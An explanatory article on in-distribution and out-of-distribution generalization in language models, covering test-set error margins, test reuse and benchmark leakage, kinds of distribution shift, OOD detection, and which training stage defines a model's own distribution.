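# In-distribution and out-of-distribution generalization in language models: definitions and accuracy-on-the-line

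## In-distribution generalization: what a held-out test set shows

Generalization is how well a machine learning model performs on examples it was not trained on. It matters for language models, which assign probabilities to text and use those probabilities to generate new text, because most of what people type into them is new. Researchers usually measure generalization on new examples from the same source as the training examples. They call performance on these examples in-distribution generalization, and performance on examples from a different source out-of-distribution generalization.

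People who choose between models often expect the one with the best score on a well-known benchmark, a standard test on which many groups compare their systems, to also do best on other text and other people's questions. Whether that expectation is justified depends partly on what the benchmark score means.

### Distributions, samples and loss

A distribution over examples assigns a probability to each possible example. If the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, an example is the text of a review paired with its correct label, and the distribution D covers every review that could turn up, weighted by how often it does. Researchers can't write D down, so they work with a sample from it. They usually assume that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example comes from the same D and no example carries information about which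 others were drawn. Rolls of a single die are i.i.d., even if the die is loaded, but cards dealt from a deck without replacement are not, because each ace dealt makes the next ace less likely.

The researcher splits the sample into a training set and a held-out test set, and uses only the training set to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The model's loss on either set is a number that is higher when its answers are worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate.

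The empirical loss, L(S), is the average loss over a finite sample S. The quantity of interest is the population loss, L(D), which is the expected loss on a fresh example from D. On the training set, the two can differ greatly. A program that stored every training review with its label would have zero empirical loss on the training set but would have to guess on every other review, an extreme case of overfitting. A model can't memorize a held-out test set in this way, because it was fixed before anyone ran it on those examples. Its losses on them are independent draws with mean L(D), so L(S) differs from L(D) only by chance.

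### The margin of error on a test score

The standard error estimates how much that luck can move a model's score. For an accuracy p on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard formula, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language models. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. If a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 test items correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, so the accuracy is 90% plus or minus 0.6 points. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the same 90% would have a margin of about 4.6 points.

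This guarantee holds for any model, however complicated, and for any D, as long as the items are i.i.d. draws from D and the model does not depend on them. But it covers only new draws from D. If the reviews are about kitchen appliances instead of films, the 0.6 points no longer apply. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes generalization in this sense as being "about doing well on more data from the same source".

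Real benchmarks fit the i.i.d. assumption imperfectly. Their questions are often written for the benchmark, not randomly sampled from an existing population. Miller handles this by assuming that the questions were drawn from an infinite, unseen "super-population", so the confidence interval applies to further questions of the same kind. Independence can fail as well. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that fails on a difficult passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this with Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

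When choosing between models, the margin of error on the difference between their scores matters more than the margin on either score. Suppose two models score 90.0% and 90.7% on the same 10,000 items. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference is 0.7 points with a margin of about 0.8, so the lead could be due to chance. But models tend to miss the same questions, and Miller's paired analysis accounts for this by using the difference on each question. If the models' item scores correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to about 0.6 and the lead is statistically significant.

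### Reusing a test set

All of this requires the model to be independent of the test set, which seldom lasts in practice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed locking them away. Earlier models' scores then influence how researchers build new ones, which can make test scores misleading even if nobody looks at individual answers. If a team tries a hundred variants and publishes the one with the best test score, part of its lead is likely to be luck on those particular items and won't carry over to new ones.

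Now suppose that somebody collects a new test set S′, from a distribution D′ that may or may not equal D, and the model's loss on it is higher. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the difference into three parts, following earlier work on images:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

- The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the bias from having chosen the model with the help of S.
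- The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is the real change in difficulty for this model between the two sources.
- The generalization gap, L(D′) − L(S′), is the luck of the draw in the new sample. The model had no contact with S′, so the ordinary confidence interval bounds it.

A model might err on 10% of the old items and 15% of the new ones. If its true error rates were 11% on D and 14.8% on D′, the five-point rise would consist of 1 point from adaptivity, 3.8 points from the change in distribution and 0.2 points from sampling error. Researchers can observe only the 10% and the 15%. To separate the parts, they can build the new test set by repeating the procedure that produced the old one. This keeps D′ close to D, so a drop in accuracy much larger than the sampling error suggests adaptivity. Miller and colleagues did this for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, and found no sign of adaptive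 overfitting.

That is a better outcome than theory guarantees. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), if k models are chosen without reference to a test set of n items, the largest error among their scores is on the order of √(log k/n). If the models are chosen in response to earlier scores, it can reach the order of √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, and ignoring constants, these errors are 2.6 and 32 points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows how to construct the bad case for yes-or-no questions by generating k predictors that answer at random, keeping those that score above 50% on the test set, and taking their majority vote. Each remaining predictor is slightly better than chance on those items by luck, and voting combines these small advantages, so the vote scores well above 50% on the test set but 50% on new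 items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a remedy, a "reusable holdout" that restricts what each query reveals about the test data, but ordinary benchmarks just report the score.

Ordinary developers build models that resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. Testing a thousand similar models therefore gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of scoring well by luck. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on small image and language tasks and picked the training settings once with a separate validation set and once with the test set itself. Picking on the test set inflated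 the scores significantly on every benchmark, but in 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark the average gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Each search covered only 30 settings, so this is evidence about modest tuning.

Reusing test items may be riskier on language-model leaderboards, because they report many tasks at once. One explanation for why reuse can be harmless is that developers react only to clear new records. With several tasks there are many ways to hold a record, and Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that this protection can then fail. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. With feedback about which entries no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks, their entry ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95%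 of trials on average. With feedback on a single overall score, the figure was 49%. How often this happens in normal development is still an open question.

### How language models are made

The account so far fits a model that learns one task from one set of labelled examples. Developers instead train language models in stages, starting with unlabelled text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as choosing the weights that maximize the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully documented Swiss family of models that were first pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. A second round of pretraining, now with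 images and audio, added 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on questions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss summed over the response tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The Apertus team used rewards that a program can verify and finished by training on preferences between responses.

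Much of the research on generalization uses "fine-tuning" in a narrower sense, to mean further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as the film reviews. The training and test sets can then come from the same D, and the definitions above apply directly. A pretrained model can also be given the task in a prompt, with no solved examples (zero-shot use) or a few (in-context use), without changing its weights. There is then no training set for the task, so it is much less clear what "in-distribution" refers to.

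When a model is pretrained on web text, its training data may include test items, which the split above doesn't account for. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested pretrained models for this by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, though none of that text was in the prompt. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points. This penalty is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, but the confidence interval is meaningless for a leaked test.

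### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. When the answer is a stretch of text, researchers use exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, or F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the fraction of words in the model's answer that are in the reference and the fraction of words in the reference that are in the model's answer. If the reference is "eleven kids" and the model answers "eleven young kids", the fractions are 2/3 and 1, the F1 is 0.8, and the exact match is 0.

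For raw text, the usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average over tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 and one with probability 1/100 has a loss of 4.6, so lower is better. Models split text into tokens differently, which makes losses per token hard to compare. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates it as the number of tokens per byte times the loss per token, divided by ln 2. For example, a loss of 2 per token, with four bytes per token, equals 0.72 bits per byte.

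The correction is incomplete. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed bits per byte for untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same, but those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text.

### Correlation and R²

Studies that compare two test sets usually plot one point per model, with its score on one set on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. The correlation coefficient r describes how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. R² is the share of the variance in the vertical scores that the best-fitting line accounts for. With one predictor, it equals r squared, so a moderate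 correlation accounts for less of the variance than the size of r might suggest. Across 85 models that differed in their tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of −0.30 between bits per byte and the score on a set of mathematics problems, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance.

R² measures how closely the models' scores fit a line, so it can be 1 even if every model scores 20 points lower on the second test set. It also depends on how widely the models' scores spread. If the scores on the horizontal axis have a standard deviation of 13 points, and models typically fall about 1 point from a line of slope 1, R² is 0.99. Among only the leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same line and scatter give an R² of 0.5. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone choosing among the best few models, even when the published R² comes from the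 wider collection.

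## What counts as out-of-distribution

A test score's confidence interval holds only for in-distribution (ID) data, so it matters which data are out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu et al., 2024) gives the standard definition, which compares the distribution of inputs and labels in the training data with their distribution in the data on which people test or use the model. The test is ID if the two distributions are equal. Any difference between them is called a distribution shift and makes the test OOD.

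### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to factor the probability that an input x turns up with a label y:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The best-known kinds of shift each change one factor and leave its partner alone.

- Covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y | x), the right label for a given input, stays the same. A company might train a classifier on reviews of its current phones and then use it on reviews of next year's models.
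- Label shift changes P(y), how common each label is, while P(x | y) stays the same. Half of the messages in a spam filter's training data might be spam, compared with a tenth of a new user's mail, even though spam and genuine messages each look as they did before.
- Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same text needs a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of studies on language, gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

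The names are not standard. That review uses "label shift" for what others call concept shift, while *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "label distribution shift" for a change in P(y).

A model that knew the right label for every possible input would lose no accuracy under covariate shift, but under concept shift, no model that sees only the text can be right on both distributions. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the input, for example by putting "mascara review:" in front of the sentence, which turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. A prompt that describes the task has the same effect.

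### Almost any two datasets differ

Under the standard definition, almost any test set collected separately from the training data is out-of-distribution, because two separately collected sets of text practically never have the same distribution. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a simple classifier to predict which of two datasets a text came from, using its words but not their order. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random text from the second dataset as more likely to belong there than a random text from the first. Guessing gives 50%. Across 12 pairs of training and test datasets, the AUROC was at least 96.7%, even though both datasets in each pair were for the same task.

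They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one dataset of each pair and tested it on both. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Trained on | Tested on | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | AUROC for telling the datasets apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
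| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1% | 67.5% | 99.8% |
| RTE | SNLI | 75.1% | 82.0% | 99.7% |

All four tests are out-of-distribution (OOD) and almost equally easy to recognise as such, but the change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 22.6 points to a gain of 6.9. Knowing that a test is OOD therefore helps very little in predicting how a model will do on it.

Randomly splitting one collection is about the only way to be sure that two datasets share a distribution. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalize to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and conclude that any useful claim about OOD generalization has to restrict the type and degree of shift. Many studies don't establish that a shift exists. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classifies work that takes one for granted as "assumed shift". Researchers often make this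 assumption because they have no access to the training data.

### Calling a single text out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is defined for distributions, but people also use it for single inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting OOD text, uses the example of a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarize news articles. Newspapers print recipes too, so this one could have come from the training distribution or a different one, even though it seems out of place.

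One possible criterion is to count an input as out-of-distribution if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. This rarely helps with text, because almost any sentence could appear in a training distribution of, for example, newspaper articles.

A more common criterion treats an input as OOD if it has low density under the training distribution. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use a simple example to show that OOD data can have higher density than the training data. Suppose the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation, ε. Under the training distribution, the average log density is −½ log 2π − ½ for the training data and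 −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for the OOD data. If ε is 0.1, these are −1.42 and −0.92, so the average log density is higher for the OOD data.

A language model can give OOD text a higher probability than in-distribution text. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a dataset of sentence pairs and treated low probability as a sign that a text was OOD. Some of their OOD examples were ordinary pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. GPT-2 tended to give these a higher probability than the unaltered pairs, because repetition is easy to predict. The AUROC was 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

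Zhang and Wischik argue that the right quantity is the likelihood ratio, the density of the input under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. In their example with ε = 0.1, the ratio for the number 0 is 10. If half of all inputs come from each distribution, a 0 is OOD with probability 10/11, or 91%. If only 1% of inputs come from the OOD distribution, the probability is 9%. The probability that an input is OOD thus depends on which OOD distribution we assume and how often inputs come from it, and in practice we seldom know either.

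Calling data out-of-distribution (OOD) also requires a threshold. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test images in three steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the images stop being in-distribution (ID). One solution they discuss is to call a set of inputs OOD once a model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This rule is unambiguous, but the same test set could be OOD for one model and ID for another. The rule also can't be used to test whether ID accuracy carries over to OOD data, because OOD accuracy would be low by definition.

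### Interpolation and extrapolation

Many people picture ID inputs as lying between the training examples and OOD inputs as lying beyond them. The convex hull makes this idea exact. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Prediction is called interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it.

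With many dimensions, however, ordinary test points fall outside the hull too. Suppose 999 training examples are each described by one measurement. A new example from the same distribution falls below the smallest or above the largest with probability 2/1,000. With 1,000 independent measurements, the probability that it stays within the training range on all of them is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The hull lies inside the box formed by these ranges, so the probability of landing in the hull is even lower.

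Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is roughly 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions. They also tested ImageNet pictures, each represented by 512 numbers from a trained network. When they kept 10 of these numbers at random, 90% of test images lay inside the hull of about a million training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

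These were ordinary held-out test images. Language models also represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there is no reason to expect the hull to work better for text. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution.

### Naming the kind of difference

Several researchers have responded by asking for a more specific term than "out-of-distribution". Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the standard definition because it could lead people to mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and offer a template for stating which shifts a study covers.

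For a film-review classifier, a transformed distribution could be the same reviews with spelling mistakes added, and a related distribution could be book reviews. A complement distribution could be everything except film reviews, such as recipes and emails, and a synthetic distribution could be sentences that a program assembles from templates. Success on misspelt film reviews is only weak evidence of success on book reviews. For recipes, neither "positive" nor "negative" is correct, so a system can at best detect that they are out-of-distribution.

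Arora and colleagues propose a division designed for text. They treat each text as a combination of semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label, and background features, whose distribution does not:

P(semantic | y) ≠ P(semantic), but P = P

In a film review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. Going from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" while the words of praise stay much the same. A semantic shift typically brings in labels the classifier never learned, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

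A method that detects one of these kinds of OOD text well can be poor at detecting the other. When Arora and colleagues trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, a background shift, a language model's probability for the text separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 66.2% for the classifier's confidence in its answer. For news stories on topics missing from the training data, a semantic shift, the AUROC was 60.2% for the language model's probability and 78.9% for the classifier's confidence.

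The division is a simplification because it assumes the two sets of features are independent, and most real shifts involve both. A background feature can also predict the label by accident. Li, Liu and colleagues describe datasets in which words such as "no" and "never" predict that two sentences contradict each other, because the people who wrote contradictions often just negated the original sentence.

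Semantic shift also depends on a fixed list of labels. *OODBench* (2026) argues that definitions based on such categories are inadequate for models that handle both images and text, because these models don't learn a closed set of categories. The same problem applies to language models trained on web text, and it is often unclear what their training distribution is.

### Hard, rare, adversarial and unseen inputs

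Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, but people often use the term for inputs that are just difficult. A model with 90% ID accuracy still gets one in ten ID examples wrong, and the model trained on RTE did better on SNLI than on its own test set. A model's uncertainty doesn't determine whether an input is OOD either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane has a feature that happens to distinguish cats from dogs. A classifier can also be uncertain about an in-distribution input, such as a lukewarm film review.

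Rare inputs can also be in-distribution. If one film review in 10,000 is in verse, a random test set of 10,000 reviews will contain about one in verse. If that share rose to half, the distribution would have shifted.

An adversarial input is one altered to make a model fail, for example by swapping letters in a word. Li, Liu and colleagues treat this as a distribution shift, since the altered texts have their own distribution, close to the original. But that distribution usually depends on the model under attack. If researchers attack two models separately, each is tested on different texts, so their scores are not comparable in the way scores on a shared test set are.

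Unseen test items are not necessarily OOD, since every item in a properly held-out test set is new to the model but in-distribution. Conversely, a model may have memorised a benchmark that looks nothing like most of its training data, so a good score on an unusual test does not by itself show that the model generalizes.

### The classical bound

Learning theory does provide one general guarantee about OOD accuracy, based on the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q assign to the same event A:

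TV(P, Q) = sup over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. "The model gets the example wrong" is one such event, and its probability under each distribution is the model's error rate there. The two error rates therefore can't differ by more than the largest difference for any event:

|error under Q − error under P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a classical version of this bound. It measures the distance between the input distributions alone and adds a separate term for changes in the labelling. Its distance is twice the total variation as defined here, which makes the bound looser. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) shows that the factor of two is unnecessary.

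Suppose a test has only arithmetic and history questions, and a model answers 95% of the arithmetic questions and 60% of the history questions correctly. If the mix changes from 90% arithmetic to an even split, with the questions within each subject unchanged, the model's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, a loss of 14 points. The total variation distance is 0.4, the change in the share of arithmetic questions, so the bound allows a loss of up to 40 points. With the extra factor of two, it would allow up to 80.

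The actual loss is the distance times the accuracy gap between the two subjects: 0.4 × (95 − 60) = 14 points. It could reach 40 points only for a model that got every arithmetic question right and every history question wrong, and that model would have scored 90% on the original mix. The 2020 paper derives a tighter bound that uses the ID error rate. In this example, the worst case is that the whole 8.5% error comes from history questions. These are now five times as common, so the error would rise to 42.5% and accuracy would fall by 34 points, which is still more than twice the actual loss.

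For real text, the bound is often too loose to be informative. The AUROC for SST-2 and IMDB rounds to 100.0%, which requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.97. At that distance, the bound allows the model's accuracy to fall from 93.8% to zero, but it actually fell by 1.8 points. Total variation is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why accuracy fell from SNLI to RTE but rose from RTE to SNLI.

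Ben-David and colleagues saw two problems with this distance: nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes in every possible event, including many that could never be the set of a realistic model's mistakes. They therefore counted only the events on which two classifiers from a chosen family H disagree. The resulting distance, d, can be estimated from unlabelled text, and the bound becomes:

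error under Q ≤ error under P + ½d + λ

Here λ is the lowest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single classifier in H achieves. If no classifier in H does well on both distributions, λ is large and the bound guarantees little. Checking this requires labels from Q, which are often unavailable. The improvement also depends on H being limited, but large neural networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

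A bound on each model's loss also does not determine which model will do best. Suppose a second model answers 92% of the arithmetic questions and 75% of the history questions correctly. It scores 90.3% on the original mix, below the first model's 91.5%, but 83.5% on the even split, above the first model's 77.5%. Such reversals are consistent with the theory, but real models' scores have often followed a much tighter pattern than the bound requires.

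## Which distribution is a language model's own?

The standard definition compares test data with the training distribution, but a language model has more than one. Developers pretrain it on web text, fine-tune it on written responses, and then reward some of its own answers to a set of prompts. Evaluators often add another candidate by calling a benchmark in-distribution (ID). A test can be ID relative to one of these distributions and out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to another, so the claim that the model with the best ID score will do best elsewhere means little until a study chooses which distribution to call ID.

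### The pretraining corpus

If the reference is the pretraining corpus, a page held out at random from the same collection is ID, while a set of exam questions or customer complaints is OOD. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the corpus as a mixture. Web pages, code and books each have their own distribution, and the developer decides how much of each to include.

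The standard definition gives odd results for mixtures. Suppose 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is in Welsh. The total variation distance between a test entirely in Welsh and the corpus is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, almost the maximum of 1, even though the model has trained on 15 billion tokens of Welsh. The same happens with any narrow test, such as one on chess or contract law, and most benchmarks are narrow.

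Researchers often can't examine the pretraining corpus. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. The pretraining data of proprietary models are usually partially observable at best. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reviewed 449 papers and found that researchers who assumed a distribution shift without checking it mostly tested pretrained models directly, and that the practice was becoming more common.

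One substitute is to check whether the test data overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* estimated with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open models, at most 5% of a set of its images overlaps with the training data. It concluded that the set is OOD for these models. But low overlap only shows that the images are new to the models, and a page held out from the pretraining corpus is also new to them even though it is in-distribution.

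Researchers can be certain which distribution is a model's own if they train the model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model on TinyStories, a corpus of stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on stories with typos. GPT-4 makes almost no typos, so theiteration data contained almost none. The paper split the text into single characters because, with ordinary tokens, a typo would also change how the word is divided. The disadvantage of this approach is that the result concerns a toy model.

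### The fine-tuning set

The textbook definition works again if the fine-tuning set is the reference. Book reviews are then OOD for a model fine-tuned on film reviews, even though its pretraining data may have included thousands of book reviews.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, a large study of image classifiers, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) first define ID as the distribution that all their models train on. They acknowledge that the additional data used for pretrained models "alters the meaning of the term", and reserve it for the task-specific training set. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, is therefore still ID for a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Without fine-tuning, the classifier depends on neither the ID nor the OOD test distribution, so they expected it to have no bias toward either.

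For chatbots, the fine-tuning set consists largely of instructions and responses. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used such a set as the reference and measured the shift from it instead of assuming one. They fine-tuned three open models on real user prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. Their main measure was MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and gets closer to 0 as they differ more. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions.

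They then compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test. GPT-4o judged the oracle's answer better 73% of the time on average. Both models had the same pretraining, so the comparison isolates the effect of the fine-tuning data. Even a small but consistent advantage could produce a 73% win rate, so the figure doesn't measure how much worse the other model's answers were.

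### The prompts used in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reference could be the pool of prompts together with the rule that assigns rewards. If the pool contains mathematics problems and a program checks the final number, new problems of that kind are ID and essay questions are OOD. A request to prove a result is also OOD, even if the problem comes from the same textbook, because a correct number is no longer enough.

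Developers publish little about these pools, but Olmo 3's training data are open. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning set contained at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

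Companies also pay for simulated tasks with automatic scoring, often to improve a model at one kind of work. In a forum comment, escher 1 infers from this that people who call an ordinary web app "in distribution" just mean it is similar enough to a task the model has trained on.

### A benchmark declared to be in-distribution

A study can also choose one dataset as the reference distribution. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on 16 datasets. They treated SQuAD as ID and the other 15 as OOD, because SQuAD is one of the largest and most studied question-answering datasets. Most of their models were fine-tuned on SQuAD or had SQuAD examples in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that the zero-shot models had neither, but it still counts their SQuAD scores as ID.

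For a zero-shot model, SQuAD and NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, are just two tests. If the researchers had chosen NewsQA as the reference, the model's ID and OOD scores would have swapped, even though the model was the same. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD may score lower on NewsQA partly because it has specialized in SQuAD. A lower NewsQA score from a zero-shot model can only mean that NewsQA is harder or that less of the pretraining text resembled it.

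### Hard cases

Wang and colleagues propose considering the distribution of every training stage. Under their definition, an input is OOD with respect to a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, and OOD for the model as a whole if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. A coding request in an unusual format, for example, might be ID for pretraining but OOD for fine-tuning. If the model then fails, the likely cause is poor instruction-following rather than missing knowledge. The definition is useful for diagnosing failures, but applying it requires deciding which stages matter and how unlikely an input must be to count as OOD.

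That decision is difficult because the usual criteria disagree about particular inputs. The table applies three of them to a web-trained model.

| Input | Absent from the training text | Improbable according to the model | Model answers badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about an invented object | OOD | Borderline | ID |
| One word repeated 1,700 times | Almost certainly OOD | ID | No correct answer to check |
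| "Who is the prime minister?", after a change since training | ID | ID | OOD |
| The product of two 20-digit numbers | OOD | OOD, like any random number | Depends on the model and its tools |
| A benchmark item leaked into training | ID | ID | Usually ID |

If the declared reference is SQuAD, all five are OOD (unless the leaked item is from SQuAD), so that definition doesn't distinguish between them.

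The invented object, a "fnurzle", comes from an online forum. The prompt is a definition of it as pink, round, corrugated and made of glass, followed by a question about what happens if somebody drops it. Nobody had written this before, but a chatbot correctly answered that it would probably shatter. It is normal for text to be new. If each of 30 tokens has a probability of 1/10 given the ones before it, the sequence has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and its expected number of occurrences in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 10⁻¹⁷. Most 30-token passages in a held-out film review are new in the same way, although the review is ID by construction.

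The repeated word has the opposite problem. Suppose the first ten repetitions have a loss of 5 each and the other 1,690 have a loss of 0.01 each, because by then the word is easy to predict. The total loss is about 67. A sensible 50-token question about the fnurzle, with a loss of 3 per token, has a total loss of 150, so the model gives it a lower probability than the 1,700 repetitions.

A question about who is prime minister may appear in the corpus thousands of times. When an election changes the right answer but not the question, this is concept shift. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting the model's weights using only users' questions cannot supply the missing fact, but a web search can. Once the search result is in the prompt, the task is ordinary reading comprehension, so the same question may be OOD for the model alone and ID for the model with a search tool.

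There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a corpus can contain hardly any of them. Random digits are also improbable, at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each, compared with under 1 bit per byte for ordinary English. But the digits in three-digit numbers and phone numbers are just as improbable, so improbability doesn't identify the longer problem as the unusual one.

Length is easier to study when we know the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch to transform strings of four letters, writing out each step. The models failed on strings of three or five letters, which are OOD under every criterion here. In another test, the models learned to apply two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. Their final answers were 100% correct because both orders give the same result, but their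 written steps were 0% correct. If we judged by accuracy, we would call this test ID when scoring the answers and OOD when scoring the steps.

### When a test leaks into training

Leakage can change the distribution as well as affect individual items, so deleting the leaked items and scoring the rest may not fully remove its effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. After fine-tuning, the unseen half was a held-out sample from the fine-tuning distribution, so it was ID in the textbook sense even though none of its items had leaked. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this was a weak check because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it.

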